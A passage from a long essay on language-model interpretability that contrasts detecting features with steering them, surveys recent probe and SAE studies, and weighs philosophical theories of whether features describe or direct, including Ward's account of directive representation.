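The filter $w = (1, -1)$ recovers the signal exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$. It gives the two sensors weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because a change in the signal affects only the first sensor. Someone who used the filter's weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor contains it.

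The conversion from one to the other, as *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* sets it out for a speech decoder, is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the recordings. If $s$ and $n$ are independent with variance 1, this gives $(1, 0)$ as it should. The filter and the pattern point the same way only if the filter's output is uncorrelated with every direction at right angles to it. Nothing in the training of a language model requires its activations to be like this.

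*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies the distinction to SAEs, treating the encoder as the filter and the decoder as the pattern. If the two sensors were coordinates of a residual stream, a good encoder vector for $s$ would be $(1, -1)$ and a good decoder vector would be $(1, 0)$. These vectors are 45 degrees apart, although the feature represents a single signal. Projecting both onto the vocabulary could give different lists of words, and the noise would be the only cause of the difference.

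A pattern doesn't show what the later layers use, either. In the first example, the pattern for $h_1$ is $(1, 0.9)$. Steering along this pattern would raise the score of "war" by 2.7, even though $h_1$ has no effect on that score, because it would also raise $h_2$. Steering along a feature's pattern can therefore succeed because of a correlated feature.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, approach the question from the model's output. The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. For the concept of female as opposed to male, subtracting the output-matrix row for "king" from the row for "queen" gives a direction for reading the concept in the last layer. The dot product of this direction with the residual stream is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king". A direction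 for writing the concept has to raise this log ratio without changing those for unrelated concepts, such as whether the next word is French or English.

Suppose the reading direction for "female" is $(1, 0)$ and the reading direction for "French" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the residual stream would make the next word more female but also more French, because its dot product with the "French" direction is 0.6. Adding $(1, -0.75)$ would raise "female" by the same amount and leave "French" unchanged. The writing direction for "female" is therefore $(1, -0.75)$, about 37 degrees from its reading direction. The two would coincide if the reading directions for "female" and "French" were at right angles.

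Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that places concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. The reading and writing directions for a concept match under this measure but may differ under the ordinary one. The account covers only the final residual stream and the output matrix, so it does not guarantee a match in earlier layers.

### Detectors that control badly, and one that controls well

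Several recent papers report directions that detect something about a model's answer but can't control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B often makes up an answer. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things.

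One comparison of detection with control used two directions built from the output matrix. The detection direction was the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". The control direction was the average row for words of refusal, such as "cannot", minus the average for words of compliance, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. Across four models from three families, the cosine between the detection and control directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

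Galeone and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that the gap is real. But it may partly reflect the method used to construct the directions, which was the same in every model. The cosine depends on the words chosen, and the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, while "It" is on the positive side of one and the negative side of the other.

Their results also show that no single angle can measure the gap between detection and control directions. A second detection direction, built from the difference between average activations on fake and real questions, worked about as well as the first, but the cosine between the two was only 0.11. Because two good detectors of the same thing can be nearly at right angles, the angle between one of them and a control direction is weak evidence of that gap.

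Control did not fail completely either. Steering with the first detection direction cut the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, though steering with the second made things worse. Galeone and colleagues also rotated the first direction by 15 degrees toward the control direction and tested it on harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on obviously fake questions and from 13% to 60% on subtler ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. However, on these harder questions they compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 fake questions, the rotated direction produced refusals on 90% and the unrotated one on 85%, a difference of one question.

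In the same paper, one direction both detects and controls output format. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The direction was the output-matrix row for an opening brace minus the row for those marks. It separated prompts that led to wrapped output from those that led to clean output. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 of the model's 26 removed the wrapping on all 32 test questions, while none of 100 random directions did.

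This agreement is not very surprising, because near the end of the model, the dot product with that direction is roughly the difference between the scores of the two possible first tokens. The detector therefore measures what the model is about to write, and adding the same vector changes what it writes. The Norlandia detector responds to a fact about the question, whereas the control direction concerns the reply. Even in the format case, a detector built from average activations was almost at right angles to the direction that worked.

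Galeone and colleagues conclude that the useful test is whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detected its behaviour almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated fake questions from real ones with a score of only about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their samples are small, and they looked closely at only two behaviours.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, would answer trivia questions wrongly. Adding the detected direction to the activations corrected none of the wrong answers in any model, at any of the six strengths they tried.

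The probes were weak, scoring between 0.58 and 0.73 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. In the five largest models, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. The steering also affected only one layer and one token position. Even an arbitrary disturbance should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a correction rate of exactly zero suggests that the edit may have changed few answers. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or the edit was badly calibrated.

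The test also counts only correct answers as success, and the direction could hardly produce those. If a model doesn't know the capital of Australia, a vector common to all its wrong answers won't contain "Canberra". At most, it might make the model decline to answer, which the test would count as a failure. A signal meaning "this answer is unreliable" could therefore have a large and sensible effect on the model's behaviour and still score zero.

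Other detectors do control what they detect. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) found directions that separated empathic from task-focused text almost perfectly in three models, though on only 15 test pairs. Steering with them succeeded in 62% to 94% of attempts, depending on the model. In the model with the highest rate, steering worked only towards empathy, and steering away from it produced empty or garbled text. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features by how well their activations matched topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. After also filtering by the output score from Arad and colleagues, they found features that steered Gemma-2 9B almost as well as a fine-tuning method, though not as well as prompting.

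### Directions the model ignores

If many directions detect a concept equally well, a probe may settle on one that the later layers hardly use. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measure a concept by the total probability $P$ of the words that express it. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation changes this probability by approximately

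$$\Delta P \approx \sigma(Jv)\;\sigma(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}(r,\, Jv).$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits on one prompt, and $r$ is a list with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the vector changes the model's output at all. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the space, equivalent to between 23 and 47 directions, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions depend on the prompt. Ordinary linear probes had only 38% more capacity than random directions. The difference between average activations with and without the concept had 26% more capacity than the probes. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, because a difference of averages points along the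 pattern for the concept, while a trained probe is a filter.

Shafran and Geva then trained new probes restricted to the directions with the most capacity. These improved the median steering score by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the original probes had steered badly largely because training happened to produce those detectors rather than nearby ones that detect almost as well and steer better. The new probes still often steered no better than the simple difference of averages.

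The second factor, responsiveness, depends only on how likely the concept's words already are. It equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is close to zero when the words are very unlikely or almost certain. Suppose the business feature raises the score of "war" by 1 in every context. After "The two firms entered a bidding", where "war" might have a probability of 0.2, this would raise the probability to 0.40. In a recipe, where "war" might have a probability of one in 100,000, the same increase in score would raise it to less than three in 100,000. The feature would seem to promote "war" only in business settings, even though it raises the word's score equally everywhere.

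In the experiments, when steering left the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Steering with random directions showed the same tendency. Open-ended prompts such as "I think" may therefore give a feature's usual words little chance to appear.

The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting each concept on different prompts and found that these directions had little in common. The best direction for one prompt kept at most 40% of its alignment on another. They then steered with the difference-of-averages directions on 16,000 passages. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. A result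 like this was likely because the formula multiplies the three factors, but the formula holds only for very small edits. The experiment shows that the pattern carries over to larger ones.

### What to rule out first

None of these causes depends on whether a feature describes or directs. Before treating a gap between two descriptions as evidence about a feature's content, a researcher should:

- Test the input-centric label on more than one corpus and on passages that nearly fit it, because a label that is wrong or too narrow can create a gap by itself.
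- Compare vocabulary projection with a method that includes the later layers, especially for features early in the model.
- Edit the feature alone, then separately edit the features most correlated with it, to find out which of them has the effect.
- Make the edit at every position where the feature is active, since its effect may come from well before the last token.
- Steer at several strengths within the range that the feature reaches on ordinary text.
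- Include prompts that normally activate the feature and on which the expected words already have some chance of appearing.
- Try several detectors of the same concept, including the difference between average activations, before concluding that the model represents the concept without using it.
- Check that the feature could in principle pass the test of control, which a signal that an answer is wrong can't do if passing requires the right answer.

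## Whether activation is indicative and effect imperative

The business feature activates on passages about companies competing, so it seems to represent that companies are competing. It also promotes "war", so it seems to be an instruction to write about war as well. One could generalize this into a rule that whatever activates a feature gives its indicative content and whatever it promotes gives its imperative content. A feature that researchers can describe better by its outputs than by its inputs would then be more imperative than indicative, and they could look for a network's goals using scores they already collect.

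Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that the concept a feature represents depends on its causal role, which includes both how inputs activate it and how it then changes the output. That view is the starting point for this conclusion, but they don't draw it themselves. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) similarly distinguishes descriptive states, which carry information about the world, from directive states, which shape what a system does. She adds that a state of either kind may fail to be a representation and that one state can be both descriptive and directive, qualifications that the rule leaves out.

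### The case for the rule

The rule is much more plausible when it appeals to training. Causes and effects alone can't support it, since a stone falling in a pond has those too. Training adjusts both the weights that activate a feature and the weights that determine its effects, so each set adapts to the other. Millikan describes the same process in animals, where signals and the proper responses to them spread together, each tailored to the other. If a feature's activation carried no useful information, or its effects never helped, training would be unlikely to keep it. So what activates a surviving feature and what it promotes both probably reflect its function.

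Some features also seem to function mainly at one end, either input or output. The Pythia feature that EleutherAI described was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation but clearly promoted "her" and "she", so the obvious explanation is that it serves to make those words more likely. The feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation had a clear trigger but no meaningful list of promoted words, so it presumably serves to track a position in the citation. The strongest version of the rule is therefore an inference to the best explanation. If a short description fits one end of a feature much better than the other, the feature's main function is probably at that end.

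A short description might also fit a feature's activation or its effect better simply because English has a word for it. But the rule has more serious problems.

### Every feature has causes and effects

Every feature that influences the output is activated by something and promotes something. The rule would therefore make every such feature a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes and directs.

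A defender could accept this. Millikan expects to find such representations wherever a signal leads to action without inference, and that may happen in a neural network. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network as a large set of learned dispositions to give particular outputs for particular inputs. The network has several intermediate stages, but each typically goes directly from its input to its output. On this view, a feature could easily resemble the hen's food call.

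Accepting it has a price, though. If every feature both describes and directs, the rule can no longer pick out the imperative ones, which was the point of having it. It would also count states that hardly anyone regards as representations. Ward discusses an example at each end. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we wouldn't say that its role is to represent them. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but they don't tell the blood to do so. (Her own proposal, roughly, is that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours.)

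The rule therefore needs some asymmetry between a feature's activation and its effect, and the simplest candidate is the difference between its input and output scores. Results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues show why this doesn't work. Labels based on activating text passed the input test more often than the output test on Gemma-2's residual stream features, but on Llama-3.1's they passed it much less often than the output test. If the difference showed whether a feature was indicative or imperative, Gemma's features would lean towards the indicative and Llama's would be mostly imperative. Both models learned to predict text, so it is much more likely that their SAEs differ, or that steering affects them differently.

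The scores from Arad and colleagues are no better for this purpose, because they can give opposite results for two features with the same trigger and the same final effect.

Millikan's account suggests a more promising asymmetry. A pure description is useless without a goal, so its effect should depend on the goals of the rest of the system, whereas a directive should produce the same outcome in a variety of circumstances. The "Spanish" vector that Gurnee and colleagues studied behaved like a description, because swapping it for "French" changed the model's answers to two quite different questions.

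This could be measured, but the existing scores don't measure it. TokenChange and the Jacobian lens both average a feature's effects over many prompts, which removes the variation that matters here. The output test for labels pools the text from three open-ended prompts, none of which sets a task.

### What a report is about

The rule also assumes that a feature reports whatever activates it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is how reports get their content.

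Suppose a hen gives her food call whenever she sees something small and yellow, which is nearly always grain where she lives. One day she calls at a yellow pebble. The call is true if it means "something small and yellow here" and false if it means "food here".

Tracking theories explain the call's content by what produces it. Ward describes a widely shared view that a state represents something if it has the function of tracking it. For Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) summarises Karen Neander's version, in which perceptual states have content when their function is to be reliably produced by features of the environment. On such a theory, it is natural to say that the call is about small yellow things, since those are what the hen's visual system responds to.

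Consumer theories explain the call's meaning by what the call is for. Millikan's chicks benefit from running to their mother only if there is food, so the call means that there is food, whatever sets it off. Similarly, David Papineau holds that a belief combines with a desire to produce actions, and that the belief's truth condition is what must hold for those actions to succeed. Shea doesn't define content by a consumer, but he too considers what a state contributes to the system's success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on his view, internal states can acquire content once a system learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

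The two approaches are closer than they sound. Dretske thought that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning recruits it, because of what it indicates, to control behaviour. So even on his account, a state that had never had any effects would have no such function.

Both kinds of theory require networks to have functions. A well-known objection to theories that rely on evolutionary history is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental physical duplicate of a person that has no history of its own. Language models also lack an evolutionary history, but they do have a history of training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares the pressure to reduce a model's training loss with natural selection, and argues that both provide a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

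The loss makes it possible to work out what a consumer theory would say about the business feature. When the next token in the training text is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -\ell_y + \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability. Raising the score of some token $w$ slightly changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_w} = p_w - \mathbf{1}[y = w].$$

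The last term is 1 if the next token is $w$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the passages where the feature is active, the rate is $p_w - q_w$, where $p_w$ is now the average probability the model gives $w$ and $q_w$ is the share of those passages in which $w$ comes next.

Suppose the rest of the network gives "war" a probability of 0.2 in these passages, and the next word is "war" in 60% of them. The rate is −0.4, so a small push towards "war" lowers the loss. If the next word were "war" in only 10%, the rate would be +0.1 and the same push would raise the loss. The condition for the feature's effect to succeed is therefore something like "'war' is more likely here than the rest of the network predicts".

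Millikan was writing about animals and people, so this is an inference from her definition. If it is right, the feature has indicative content that a researcher would find by studying what it promotes. The input-centric label "competitive business situations" would describe the evidence for that content but not the content itself.

Consumer theories have difficulties too. Business rivalry, words such as "bidding" and a high chance of "war" tend to occur together in the training text, so it may be unclear which of them the feature is about. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a general objection of this kind, that behaviour and evolutionary history may leave content indeterminate.

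A single feature may also be too small a unit to describe or direct. As *Making AI Intelligible* explains, Papineau assigns content mainly to whole beliefs and desires rather than to their parts. Shea, writing about networks, treats patterns of activation across a layer as the representations, not the activity of individual nodes. A direction from an SAE involves many neurons, so it is closer to such a pattern than a single neuron is. But it is still only one component of the layer's pattern, and perhaps can no more be true by itself than the word "war" can.

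A defender of the rule can adopt a tracking theory, which would preserve the claim that activation is indicative. But tracking theories don't explain orders, since, as Ward points out, a directive representation need not track anything in the environment. Millikan's theory does explain orders, but it doesn't support the claim that a state reports whatever activates it. It also counts an effect as an order only if the state has the function of producing that effect. Neither theory on its own supports both halves of the rule.

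One could consistently use a tracking theory for indicative content and Millikan's for imperative content, and reports and orders may well need different explanations. But the rule would have to change. Besides listing what a feature promotes, a researcher would also have to show that producing those effects is the feature's function.

### Steering a report

If steering a model by turning up a feature makes it do something, the feature can seem to be an instruction to do it.

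But false reports change behaviour too. If someone convinced you that it was raining, you would probably take an umbrella, but that would not make your belief an order to take one. Likewise, artificially strengthening a state that reports something should make the system act as if the report were true.

The "primary" feature fits this description, since steering strongly with it made the model write "school" as if it had just read "primary". Arad and colleagues found something similar with a feature in layer 13 of Gemma-2 2B. The tokens it promotes are mostly forms of "enter" and "entry", with "into" near the end of the list. When they steered with it, the model wrote "into a room" and "into the hall" where no verb called for "into". The most natural reading is that the feature normally indicates that a form of "enter" has just occurred.

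A model trained on the board game Othello gives a clearer case, because we know what its internal states could report, namely the positions of the pieces. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model only to predict legal moves. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the model developed an internal representation of the board, and editing this representation changed its behaviour. A system that uses a report of the board to predict moves should respond this way, because which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are. The paper also cautions that a mapping between internal states and something external doesn't establish that the model represents it. The editing experiment provides more evidence than a mapping does, because it shows that the model's later computation depends on the state. It doesn't show whether that state describes the board,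 directs the choice of a move, or does both.

Defenders of the rule might reply that a true output feature behaves differently. Steering with the "hair" feature produced fluent text about hair, not about something that usually follows the word.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the feature's input score of 0 shows only that the tokens that most activate it are not on its list of hair words. Suppose those tokens are words such as "blonde" and "curly". The feature could then be a report that a description of someone's hair has begun, and steering would make the model continue as if one had. To tell a report from an order in this way, a researcher would need to know what triggers the feature and check whether the steered text is more than a normal continuation of that trigger.

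### Forecasts and choices

Even if a feature's function is to promote "war", it might be contributing either to a prediction of how the text continues or to a choice of what to write.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of where randomness enters AI agents, makes the forecast reading look natural. The network only assigns a score to every candidate token, and a separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one.

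Pretraining gives a stronger reason to prefer that reading. The text is fixed during pretraining, and the model receives the real next token whatever it predicted. The business feature therefore can't make "war" appear, and promoting the word helped reduce the loss only when "war" was already the next token. On a theory like Millikan's, a thing's function depends on past effects that explain why it persists. The feature never made texts contain "war" during pretraining, so it can't have acquired that function there. This too is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from her definition.

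The feature may still have the function of making later layers raise the score of "war". Its content would then technically be imperative, with those layers as the consumer. It would be like an instruction to a weather forecaster to put the chance of rain at 70%, which directs the forecaster but not the weather. People looking for a model's goals are generally not looking for this kind of instruction.

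The case for the choice reading starts from the fact that, during generation, the decoder adds the selected token to the text, the model processes it, and everything after that depends on it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) distinguishes two possible requirements for an intention to communicate. One is that the words arise from an internal representation of an intended meaning, which, in the paper's view, language models have. The other, more demanding requirement is goal-directed planning.

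In the couplet experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, steering often changed the rhyme at the end of the next line. Planning could explain this result, but so could forecasting. Anyone forecasting how a rhyming couplet will continue would also think ahead to the rhyme. Changing the expected rhyme would change the rest of the forecast, and therefore the line the model wrote.

Perhaps a feature can both describe and direct, as Millikan thinks an intention does. She notes that the sentence "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the form of a prediction but functions as an order. She also cites cells in the motor cortex of monkeys that fire both when a monkey is about to grasp something and when it sees another monkey do so. She speculates that young children may imitate others using representations that both picture what the other person is doing and direct what the child does.

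A language model is similar in one way. It learns from text by human writers and then uses the same features to write, so a feature that predicts what a person would say next comes to influence what the model says. But a forecast can bring about what it predicts without being an order, as when a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail causes a run on it. In Millikan's examples, guiding the action is part of the representation's function, and pretraining alone doesn't seem to give features that function.

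### Does reinforcement learning change this?

Most models that people use are trained further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole replies and is rewarded according to how good they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, describes the language model in this setting as an actor whose actions are tokens. A second component, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference model.

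The similarity to pretraining is easiest to see in the size of the update to each score. Pretraining moves the score of token $w$ against the derivative given above, so the change is proportional to

$$\mathbf{1}[y = w] - p_w.$$

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for a language model, the change is proportional to

$$A\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y = w] - p_w\big),$$

where $A$ is the amount by which the reward for the reply exceeded what the critic expected. The formulas differ only by this factor. But $y$ is now a token that the model produced, where before it was a token that a human wrote, and $A$ depends on what happened as a result. A feature that promotes $w$ can therefore survive because writing $w$ led to a good outcome. Pretraining could never provide such a reason.

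The difference between pretraining and training with rewards is important on theories that tie content to the history of a state's effects. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who are sympathetic to the idea that models with only pretraining lack functions that involve the world beyond the text. If training rewards a feature's effects on replies, the feature could acquire the function of producing those effects, which is closer to what Millikan requires of a directive.

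The forecast reading may also survive training on rewards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a simple model that has to multiply a string of 1s and −1s. Some training examples give the answer directly, and others work it out in steps. In the STaR method, the model trains on its own answers that earned the reward. The paper proves that the first round is equivalent to ordinary next-token prediction on a different mixture of long and short answers.

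For instance, suppose 10 of every 100 answers are long and all correct, while the other 90 are short guesses, half of them correct. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 10 long ones and 45 short ones, so the share of long answers rises from 10% to about 18%. The model then learns to predict text from this new mixture. One could describe the trained model as choosing to work things out more often, or as predicting text in which people do so.

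The proof covers one method in a very simplified setting. But both readings probably fit the probabilities of any trained model, since any set of next-token probabilities could be a forecast of some body of text. The readings differ in how they explain why the model has those probabilities. Someone who thinks that content depends on a system's history can therefore hold that reinforcement learning changes the content, while someone who considers only the model's current computation will need other evidence.

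*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) by giving both the same text at every step. When their most likely next tokens differed, the procedure used the RL model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the original model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model. If RL does introduce choices, those that visibly depart from the original model's forecast may be confined to a small share of the text.

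The other 96% may no longer be only forecasts. Reinforcement learning might reinforce something the model already does, and a feature could then gain a new function while its effects stayed the same. The comparison is also between the models' outputs, so it can't show which features changed.

### A handle on the output

A more general objection applies whichever theory of content one accepts. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools built from SAE features, describes steering as based on the hypothesis that models encode concepts and behaviours as directions. If they do, increasing the activation along a direction should move the model's computation towards the corresponding concept. Researchers often reason in the other direction too, taking successful steering as evidence that the model represents the concept as that direction.

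Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this second inference fails. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ reliably makes the model more polite. What the experiment establishes is that

$$p\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := h + \alpha v)\big)$$

varies with the strength $\alpha$, where $y$ is the output and "do" indicates that the researcher sets the activation. They call $v$ a control handle. To say that the model represents politeness with $v$ is to claim much more, namely that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable through which the model's own computation produces polite text.

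In the earlier example with two features, the output depends only on $h_2$, with a gradient of $(0, 3)$. Adding $(0, 1)$ raises the output by 3, but so does adding $(5, 1)$ or $(-2, 1)$. Infinitely many handles are equally effective, and most of them also change $h_1$, so they can't all be the variable that the model uses. A handle may also combine several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

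To close the gap, Joshi and colleagues look for evidence that the vector is stable and reusable. It should have the same effect on new kinds of text and change little besides the concept. Ideally, interventions on it should also combine with the model's other computations as a correct account of those computations would predict.

They make a similar point about input-centric labels, which don't show that a feature has any causal role. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They based these ratings partly on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may not always mean strictly.

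Some researchers would reply that they only need a vector that steers the model. If it makes the model polite in the situations that matter, its role in the model's own computation may be of little interest. Joshi and colleagues answer that success in tests is informative only if it rules out explanations on which the vector would fail elsewhere. Whether or not that is the right standard for steering in general, someone searching for the model's goals can't give the pragmatic reply, because they want to know what the model is already doing, and a steering vector might make it do something it would never have done otherwise.

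Joshi and colleagues don't discuss imperative content, but their approach suggests why the rule fails. They compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, recording what activates a feature and steering with it may not distinguish a report from an order, because both could have the same trigger and the same average effect. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change something else, such as the model's task or the means available for doing it.

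### What remains of the rule

Part of the rule still holds. If a directive must have the function of bringing something about, knowing what activates a feature isn't enough to tell what, if anything, it directs. A researcher must also know its effects. An output-centric description gives candidates for the imperative content if it is accurate and covers effects that occur in normal operation.

We can't conclude that a feature is more imperative because it is easier to describe by its outputs than by its inputs. Which description is easier depends on the model, the test and the words available, and no theory of content considered here treats that difference as a measure of how imperative the feature is.

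A difference between the two descriptions is also a poor guide to whether a feature describes or directs. The "primary" feature probably only reports a word, yet what activates it differs from what it promotes. But the two contents of an intention are the same, so a feature that worked like an intention might have two matching labels and look unremarkable.

A better question is whether a feature exists because of its effects on what the model does. If the reasoning about training is correct, a feature that reinforcement learning kept because of its effect on replies is a stronger candidate for imperative content than one with the same effect that pretraining alone produced. This is an inference, and testing it would require following a feature through training and showing that the reward depended on what the feature promoted. Even that would not show whether the feature directs the model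 towards an outcome or only triggers one fixed response.

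## What separates an instruction from a mere trigger

When a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, its muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward calls this firing a trigger, meaning a state that reliably brings about one behaviour without representing anything to be done. She contrasts it with a state of a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements. This state makes the monkey grasp an object, but the monkey may use different fingers or move its arm differently depending on the object and where its hand starts. Ward counts this state as a representation of grasping.

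### Ward's criterion

Ward's reason is that content should help to explain something. The motoneuron releases a neurotransmitter and the muscle contracts, and calling the firing a command would add nothing to that account. In the premotor case, the monkey grasps slippery and awkwardly shaped objects with different movements. Saying that one state represents the grasp explains why these movements all end in a grasp.

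On her account, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to some outcome and could bring about that outcome through different behaviours.

"Specific" means, roughly, that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes states that contribute to nearly everything. Some states of the cerebellum keep the body balanced, and throwing a ball requires balance, but those states don't represent "throw the ball".

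The word "could" also matters, because a state that has always produced the same hand movement still qualifies if it would produce a different movement, with the same result, after the loss of a finger or with something blocking the arm. A record of what the state has done so far therefore isn't enough to tell whether it qualifies. Somebody has to change the circumstances, or understand the mechanism well enough to predict what would happen if they changed.

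Outcomes can be large or small. Ward's examples include an intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which a person might carry out by going to a shop, asking a neighbour or looking in the garden. The same thing can be an outcome in one explanation and a behaviour in another. For example, grasping is the outcome of various finger movements and also one way of getting hold of a drink.

### Price's rival account

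In *Functions in Mind*, Carolyn Price (2001) bases content on functions. As Ward first reads her, a state has imperative content only if the movements it leads to serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of their eyes, so we have to mention the person's goal to explain why raising it was the right thing to do. The heart always moves blood for the same purpose, so we can explain its work without mentioning a goal.

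Ward objects that this ignores what happens inside the system. A bacterium's flagellum may sometimes move it towards food and sometimes away from danger, but the mechanism behind the movement may be far too simple to represent either aim.

Price's text also allows a stricter reading, on which different states must be able to cause the same movement, and the movement's function must depend on which state caused it. The dance that guides honeybees to nectar fits this reading. Depending on the wind, the same flight movements can serve to reach different places on different days, so dances for different places can produce the same movements. Ward agrees that the dance is directive, but for the opposite reason, which is that a single dance gets bees to a single place by whatever flying the wind requires.

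Price and Ward disagree about an animal whose navigation system only ever takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price thinks the system has no goal that it needs to represent, because all the animal's movements serve the same function. Ward thinks it could have such a goal. If a single state makes the animal swim in water and fly in air, and the animal gets home either way, the state's content helps explain how it does so. She also sees no reason why one state's status should depend on whether other states cause the same movement.

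If a language model pursued a single goal in every conversation, Price's account, read this way, might imply that the model doesn't represent that goal. On Ward's account, a researcher could still look for a representation of it.

### Objections to the criterion

The most serious objection is about how to count behaviours. A motoneuron connects to its muscle at many junctions, so it arguably has many ways to make the muscle contract. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are different behaviours, Ward's examples of mere triggers would count as representations.

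Ward sketches two replies without fully committing to either. The first is that the purpose of the explanation may determine which differences count, and scientists seldom care which junction released the neurotransmitter. But then a state would be a representation only relative to somebody's purpose. The second is that two behaviours may count as different only if the consumer treats them differently. Ward admits that this could be circular, or could replace one counting problem with another.

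The problem is worse in a neural network, where a feature's vector affects many later components in combinations that change with every prompt. If each combination counted as a separate behaviour, almost every feature would pass. It seems more sensible to count behaviours in the text the model writes, though this choice depends on the purpose of the count.

Another objection comes from the sender-and-receiver model of signals. Following David Lewis, several philosophers hold that a signal is imperative when the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and indicative when the receiver deliberates. This seems to reverse Ward's view, since it ties orders to fixed behaviour. She replies that these philosophers are only classifying signals they already assume to be representations. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation, each heartbeat would be an order to the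 blood. The two views may also largely agree, since "responds in the same way" could mean that the receiver brings about the same distant outcome by whatever behaviour is needed.

Ward's criterion would also disqualify many states that neuroscientists describe as representing motor commands or goals. She considers this a strength, because she thinks scientists use "represent" too loosely.

### Beliefs are flexible too

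Leading to different behaviour in different situations isn't enough to make a state imperative, because beliefs do that too. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls an internal state a "decoupled representation" if it tracks some aspect of the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Ward points out that this is his counterpart of the everyday notion of belief, whereas she is concerned with states that direct behaviour.

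An intention to get eggs leads a person to get them by one route or another, but the effect of a belief that the shop closes at six depends on what the person wants. A shopper with that belief hurries to arrive before six, while a burglar waits until later.

To put this more generally, let $s$ be the state, $c$ the circumstances, including any obstacles, and $g$ the system's other aims. Behaviour and outcome both depend on all three:

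$$b = b(s, c, g), \qquad O = O(s, c, g).$$

Combining the two accounts gives the following contrast. It is an inference, since Ward and Sterelny don't state it themselves.

| With $s$ held fixed | If the circumstances change | If the other aims change |
|---|---|---|
| Mere trigger | The behaviour stays the same, even if it no longer works | The behaviour stays the same |
| Imperative state | The behaviour changes and the outcome stays the same | The outcome stays the same, unless a stronger aim overrides it |
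| Indicative state | The behaviour changes to suit the current aims | The outcome changes |

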